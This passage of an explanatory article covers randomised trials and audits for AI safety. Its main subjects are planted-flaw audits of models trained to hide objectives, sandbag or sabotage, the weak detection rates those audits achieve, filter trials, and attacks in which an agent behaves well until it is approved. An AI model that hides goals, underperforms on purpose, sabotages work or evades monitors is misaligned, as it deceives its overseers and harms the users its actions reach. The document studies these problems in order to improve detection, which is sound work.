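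| Sham controls | Training runs, or networks for a tool to explain | Similar training without the safety content, or a network of random numbers | Misbehaviour, or the tool's accuracy | The sham may have effects of its own |
| Planted-flaw audit | The model that each auditor examines | Innocent models, or auditors without the tool | Flaws found and false alarms | Planted flaws may differ from natural ones |
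| Staggered rollout | The date on which each account gets a filter | Accounts still waiting | Harm per account | The control group disappears |
| Covert testers | The version of the product each tester uses | The product without the safeguard | Whether testers obtain something dangerous | Testers are not real criminals |
| Human participants | The tool or screen each person uses | The usual tool or screen | Dangers caught, or tasks completed | Volunteers and artificial tasks |

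### Copies, accounts and people

When a trial compares copies of a model, the sample size is the number of training runs, however many questions the copies answer. Two runs from the same starting model can differ because of random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. A million answers from one pair of copies would therefore measure the difference between them very precisely, but wouldn't show that the practice caused it.

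There are 20 ways to divide six training runs into a treated group of three and a control group of three. If the practice has no effect, the chance that every treated run behaves better than every control, or that every one behaves worse, is 2 in 20 (10%). With four runs in each group, the chance is 2 in 70 (about 3%). A developer could afford this many runs for a small model or a short course of safety training, but probably not for the full training of its largest model.

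Any further training changes a model, so a copy that gets none is a weak control for testing safety training. A better control would get sham training, which uses the same number of examples as the safety training, in the same format, but with harmless requests in place of dangerous ones. The random networks that Adebayo and colleagues used to test explanation maps served as a similar control in interpretability research. But if practice on harmless requests makes a model more willing to comply with all requests, the comparison will make the safety training look more effective than it is.

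Companies rarely switch a filter on for everyone at once, so they can randomize the order in which accounts get it. Each week, they can then compare the accounts that have the filter with those still waiting. No account goes without the filter permanently, but the trial would miss harm that takes months to appear, because by then every account would have the filter and no control group would remain.

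A company that cannot randomise can improve on a simple before-and-after comparison by projecting the earlier trend forward. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) describes an imaginary organisation whose results were already improving when it launched an AI system. Its average results were better after the launch than before, but worse than the earlier trend would have reached, so the system apparently did harm that a simple comparison would miss. Projecting the trend still assumes that nothing else changed.

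Covert testers pose as ordinary users. The US Government Accountability Office's undercover tests had no comparison group without safeguards. A trial of a chatbot safeguard would randomly assign half the testers to accounts where the company had switched it off, without telling any of the testers which half they were in.

Trials with human participants can test safeguards too. Hong and colleagues compared novices who had unfiltered AI models with novices who had only the internet. A third group with the filters switched on would have shown what the filters prevent. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make AI systems misbehave, both with and without AI assistance. Assistance raised their average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%, but they often accepted the assistant's judgements and draft reports with little change. Testing each person both ways keeps differences in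 skill between people from affecting the comparison. However, what people learn in one round can affect the next, so researchers should randomize the order.

### Planted-flaw audits

When auditors examine a real model and find nothing wrong, the model may be sound or the audit may have missed a flaw. In a planted-flaw audit, the organisers put a flaw in the model themselves, so they know there is one to find.

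In the best-known example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models used in its training, even where those scores were wrong, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The successful teams could study the model's internals and training data, while the team that failed could only exchange messages with it.

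This suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to be sure. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with restricted access. The teams also had no models without a problem to examine, so nobody could tell how often they would have reported a problem that wasn't there.

#### Adding innocent models

The UK's AI Security Institute included innocent models in its own audit for sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave one team five models. Two performed badly on some tests unless the input contained a hidden signal. The other three were innocent, but the organisers had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false accusations.

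After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and were confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was sandbagging. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

Training on one correct demonstration of a task was enough to make both sandbagging models perform at their full ability, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. Developers may therefore find it easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it.

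Anthropic got a much better result when it tested a lighter version of its own pre-release audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on five models, three trained to sabotage work at the company and two innocent. One innocent model's only extra training was on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for its models, so it was close to a sham control. The auditor, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, classified all five models correctly within two hours. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time.

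The automated part of the audit did less well, with its overall report and average scores exposing only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor caught the other two by reading the most suspicious individual conversations.

Concealment probably explains much of the difference between the two audits. The institute's organisers were trying to fool the auditors, whereas Anthropic's saboteurs had not been trained to hide and sometimes stated their goal outright. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence that its audit can catch a careless saboteur, but little evidence that it can catch a careful one.

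#### Comparing auditing tools

People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that avoid this problem because they can start afresh each time. A single agent found the hidden objective from the 2025 audit in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised that to 42%. Anthropic had used the same audit to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar audit.

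Sheshadri and colleagues applied the idea on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making 896 attempts per set. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described that model's behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
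|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues a piece of raw text* | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message* | 53.2% |
| The agent writes the start of the model's answer* | 51.6% |
| Reports from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

*With a second model that writes a varied set of prompts.*

Without the second model, the three best techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so most of their benefit came from the second model's help in using them. Some tools made the agent perform worse. The "honest" models often reported faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. A developer who checked only whether each tool's output contained a clue would have missed this.

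How researchers plant the flaw also affects which tools appear to work. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of the 56 models on documents describing the behaviour and others on example conversations, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Average success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

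A clumsy method of planting a flaw can also damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 models from an earlier collection, keeping each one's hidden rule but changing the training method. The originals scored only 86% as well as the unaltered model on a test of ordinary conversation. One interpretability tool, which reads a model's unfinished predictions from its middle layers, improved most on the models that regained the most general ability. A tool may therefore fail in an audit because planting the flaw damaged the model in other ways. Even when the training is careful, it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones, according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026).

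#### Auditing research

Companies increasingly use AI to do safety research, so auditors may also need to catch a model that sabotages an experiment. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert play the saboteur. The expert completed 10 research projects honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 randomly assigned audits. They had 90 minutes for each audit and could use AI assistance and run experiments.

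Auditors estimated the probability that each project had been sabotaged. In random pairs of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the sabotaged project had the higher estimate 59% of the time (margin of error 37% to 77%), while guessing would give 50%. Auditors fully identified only 17% of the sabotage. The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, rated the sabotaged project higher 73% of the time and fully identified 32% of the sabotage without running experiments, although its advantage over people is uncertain.

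False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. At one threshold, auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged projects and 31% of honest ones. If 1% of 10,000 projects were sabotaged, they would flag:

100 × 51% = 51 sabotaged projects

9,900 × 31% = 3,069 honest projects

Only 1.6% of the flagged projects would contain sabotage. One person produced all the sabotage in the experiment, so another saboteur might be easier or harder to catch. But researchers could measure the false alarms only because the experiment included honest projects as controls.

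### A filter trial from start to finish

Audits measure whether people find flaws, but a trial in real use can measure harm. Take an invented company whose programming agent sometimes deletes or leaks users' data. The company has built a filter to block dangerous commands and wants to know whether it prevents losses. Before the trial starts, it publishes a plan:

1. **Accounts:** every active account takes part, and accounts that share files count as one.
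2. **Assignment:** a computer gives the filter to a random half.
3. **Control:** the other half keep all existing safeguards. The new filter runs silently on their accounts, causing the same delay but blocking nothing.
4. **Outcome:** the trial counts accounts with at least one serious loss or leak of data in eight weeks that the user had not asked for.
5. **Judges:** outsiders decide which incidents count, without knowing whether the account had the filter.
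6. **Analysis:** the company compares the two groups as chance assigned them, even if some users switch the filter off.

Outsiders could not read the records of every account, so the company needs a way to find possible incidents. It could compare users' files before and after each session and send both groups the same short survey. It should not search with the filter itself, because the search would miss the same incidents that the filter failed to stop. Suppose that each group would have 40 incidents without the filter, and that the filter can recognise half of them. It stops 20 incidents in the filtered group and misses the other 20. If the company then uses the filter to search the records, it will find 20 incidents in the control group and none in the filtered group, so the filter will seem to have prevented every incident when it prevented only half.

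The judges should see what happened to the user's data, with any messages from the filter removed. Two judges could assess each incident independently, and a third could settle disagreements.

#### How many accounts

Suppose that one account in 10,000 suffers a serious incident in eight weeks, and the company wants to detect a filter that cuts this to one in 20,000. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of accounts needed in each group:

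n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the filter and p₂ is the rate with it. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level (a one-in-20 chance of seeing a difference when there is none), and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power (a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it is real).

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00009999 + 0.00005) ÷ (0.00005)²

n ≈ 470,000

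The trial therefore needs about 940,000 accounts, or 470,000 in each group. The company can expect about 71 incidents, 47 among the controls and 24 in the filtered group. The precision of the result depends mainly on how many incidents the company finds, so if its search finds only 80% of them, it will need about 590,000 accounts in each group.

Trials with covert testers can be far smaller because the testers try to cause the harm. If testers succeed half the time without a safeguard and a quarter of the time with it, the same formula gives 55 independent tests per group. Such a trial would measure how well the safeguard resists a determined person, but not how many such people there are.

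#### Reading the result

If the control group has 47 incidents and the filtered group has 24, the filter has cut incidents by about 49%, with a margin of error from 17% to 69%. The company would have good evidence that the filter works, but only a rough measure of how well.

If the counts were 40 and 36, the result would be inconclusive, because the margin of error would run from a 43% cut to a 41% increase. The company could extend the trial, or use an equivalence test if it had registered in advance the smallest benefit worth having.

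#### When nothing goes wrong

If no failures occur in a test, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit on the true rate. With zero failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit is about 3 ÷ n. The rule works because a rate of 3 ÷ n would produce no failures only about 5% of the time:

(1 − 3/n)^n ≈ e^−3 ≈ 5%

If a test of 520 prompts produces no failures, the true failure rate could therefore still be about 0.6%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a developer needs 30,000 independent cases without a failure, and to rule out a rate above one in a million, it needs three million. Such a test limits how high the failure rate could be with the safeguard, but it does not show that the safeguard lowered the rate, because there might have been no failures without it either.

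### What breaks the arithmetic

#### Repeated use

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Someone who runs risky commands on Monday will probably run more on Tuesday. If each account contributes m conversations and the correlation between two conversations from the same account is r, a trial that counts conversations must be larger by this factor:

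1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 conversations per account and a correlation of 0.1, the trial would need 2.9 times as many conversations, or about 1.4 million in each group instead of 470,000. The invented company avoids this problem by counting each account once. The rule of three also assumes independent cases, and 30,000 attempts by one tester using one favourite trick are not independent.

#### Attackers who move or adapt

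Attackers create a different problem because they can respond to the trial. Suppose a trial tests a filter against deliberate misuse, with 100 attackers in each group. The filter stops 50 attackers, who then open new accounts, happen to be assigned to the control group, and succeed there. All 200 attackers eventually succeed, but the trial would show 150 successes in the control group and 50 in the filter group, which looks like a two-thirds reduction.

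The benefit could also shrink after the trial. Attackers have little reason to study the filter while only half of accounts have it, but they will have to once every account does. A company could give some covert testers several weeks to practise against the filter and see how quickly the benefit disappears.

An attacker can also wait until the test is over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, compares this to the devices that made cars meet emissions limits only during tests. He considers an attacker who can interfere with an AI agent but leaves it alone until an evaluator approves it. If the agent then works without inspection, the attacker can cause at least this many extra violations on average:

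tasks after approval × (violation rate under attack − normal rate) × chance that an unattacked agent passes

If an attacker has a 95% chance of passing the test and then raises the violation rate from 1% to 50% over 1,000 tasks, this causes about 466 extra violations on average. A longer or stricter test reduces this number only if it also makes innocent agents less likely to pass. The result depends on the strong conditions that the attacker leaves no trace during the test, knows when approval comes, and still has access afterwards.

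Singh also tried this with a simulated banking assistant. It passed the test in all 48 trials, and the same assistant then continued both with and without the attack. It violated a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks under attack, compared with none of the 191 tasks it finished without the attack.

Continued monitoring helped in a separate experiment. A monitor that could permanently stop the agent reduced violations from an average of 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 planned tasks, even though the attacker knew how the monitor worked. But the agent attempted only about 12 of the 24 tasks because the monitor stopped it, so violations per attempted task fell less, from 50% to about 31%. The monitor never stopped an agent that was not under attack.

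#### Models replaced during the trial

A company may replace its model during an eight-week trial. If both groups get the new model on the same day, the comparison stays fair, but the result will be an average over two models and may not be accurate for either. If the new model also halves the rate of incidents in both groups, the trial will need about twice as many accounts to detect the same proportional benefit.

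The company could keep the old model running for everyone in the trial, but that is a problem if the new one fixes a security flaw. It could instead assign the filter separately within each version and report both results. If it expects to keep the filter for years, it could always leave a small random group without it, as long as the possible harm is minor.

### Rules for randomised studies of AI

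In May 2026, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* set out 33 guidelines for trials that measure how AI affects people. The guidelines rest on five principles: researchers should measure what they claim to measure, rule out other causes, define the people and settings to which a result applies, collect enough data, and let others check the work.

Many of the guidelines adapt medical practice to problems that are worse in AI. People in a control group can easily open another chatbot, so researchers should record which tools everyone used. They should also keep the model version fixed. The control group should get an interface that looks the same but has the AI features turned off, much like a sham operation. Researchers should report which participants, assessors and analysts knew who was in which group. They should also list possible harms before the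 trial begins, a requirement that might have drawn more attention to the deaths in the lorcainide trial.

The guidelines recommend a 0.5% significance level for new claims about cause and effect, ten times stricter than usual. At that level, the filter trial would need about 800,000 accounts in each group. However, the guidelines allow a looser standard for large registered trials. This seems sensible for rare harms, where insisting on 0.5% could mean no trial is run.

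The guidelines do not cover comparisons between model copies, and nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. They are also demanding, and they warn against adopting only some of their recommendations, since a large sample cannot make up for a badly chosen outcome.

#### Registering the analysis

Registration means publishing the plan, including the main outcome and method of analysis, before collecting data. Without it, researchers can try many analyses and report the one that worked. If a filter does nothing and a company checks 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference:

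1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

AI researchers also have freedom in how they score results. Gringras found that a simple keyword method for recognising refusals would have changed four of five exploratory findings, and calls registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Wilder and Zhou point out that AI conferences do not require registration even for field trials. Many economics and medical journals would not publish an unregistered trial. Wilder and Zhou want authors to declare whether they registered.

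Registration would also give AI safety research a public record of trials that were started but never reported. Companies might object that a public plan would help attackers study a safeguard, but they could file the full plan with an outside body and publish only the date, main outcome measure and sample size until the trial ends.

### When withholding a safeguard is defensible

The strongest ethical objection to the filter trial is that half the users go without protection. If the filter works as well as the company hopes, its absence will cause about 24 extra incidents in the control group:

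470,000 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) ≈ 24

The company can justify a trial only if it does not know whether the filter works. A new filter might block useful commands, or make users less careful because they feel protected. If nobody runs a trial and the filter is useless, every user may rely on it for years.

The case for a trial is stronger if the possible losses are limited and recoverable, and if the company could not give everyone the filter immediately. The company can then stagger the rollout and randomize only the order in which people get the filter. An outside committee can check the results partway through and stop the trial early if the filter is clearly helping or doing harm.

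The case is much weaker when the potential victims are not users. A user who accepts a small risk to their own files has not agreed to let a stranger use the same product to plan an attack. To study such dangers, investigators should use supervised covert testers, or volunteers working with harmless materials, as in the biology trial.

An add-on trial, in which everyone keeps the existing safeguards, removes most of the ethical objection but measures only what the new safeguard adds to them. A developer could test whether two layers of protection stop the same attacks by running a laboratory trial with four groups of testers. One group would face both layers, one would face only the first, one would face only the second, and one would face neither.

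Trials could not establish some safety claims even with perfect ethics and unlimited money. Suppose a company says that its safeguards keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in 1,000. By the rule of three, it would need 3,000 independent years without a catastrophe to show this from experience alone. A model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do damage would also pass any test that ends before that opportunity arises. Investigators can still test parts of the company's argument, such as whether its audits catch a saboteur that is trying to hide, or whether its monitors stop an agent before it does damage. Failing one of these trials would be a good reason to doubt the one-in-1,000 figure, but passing all of them would not prove it.
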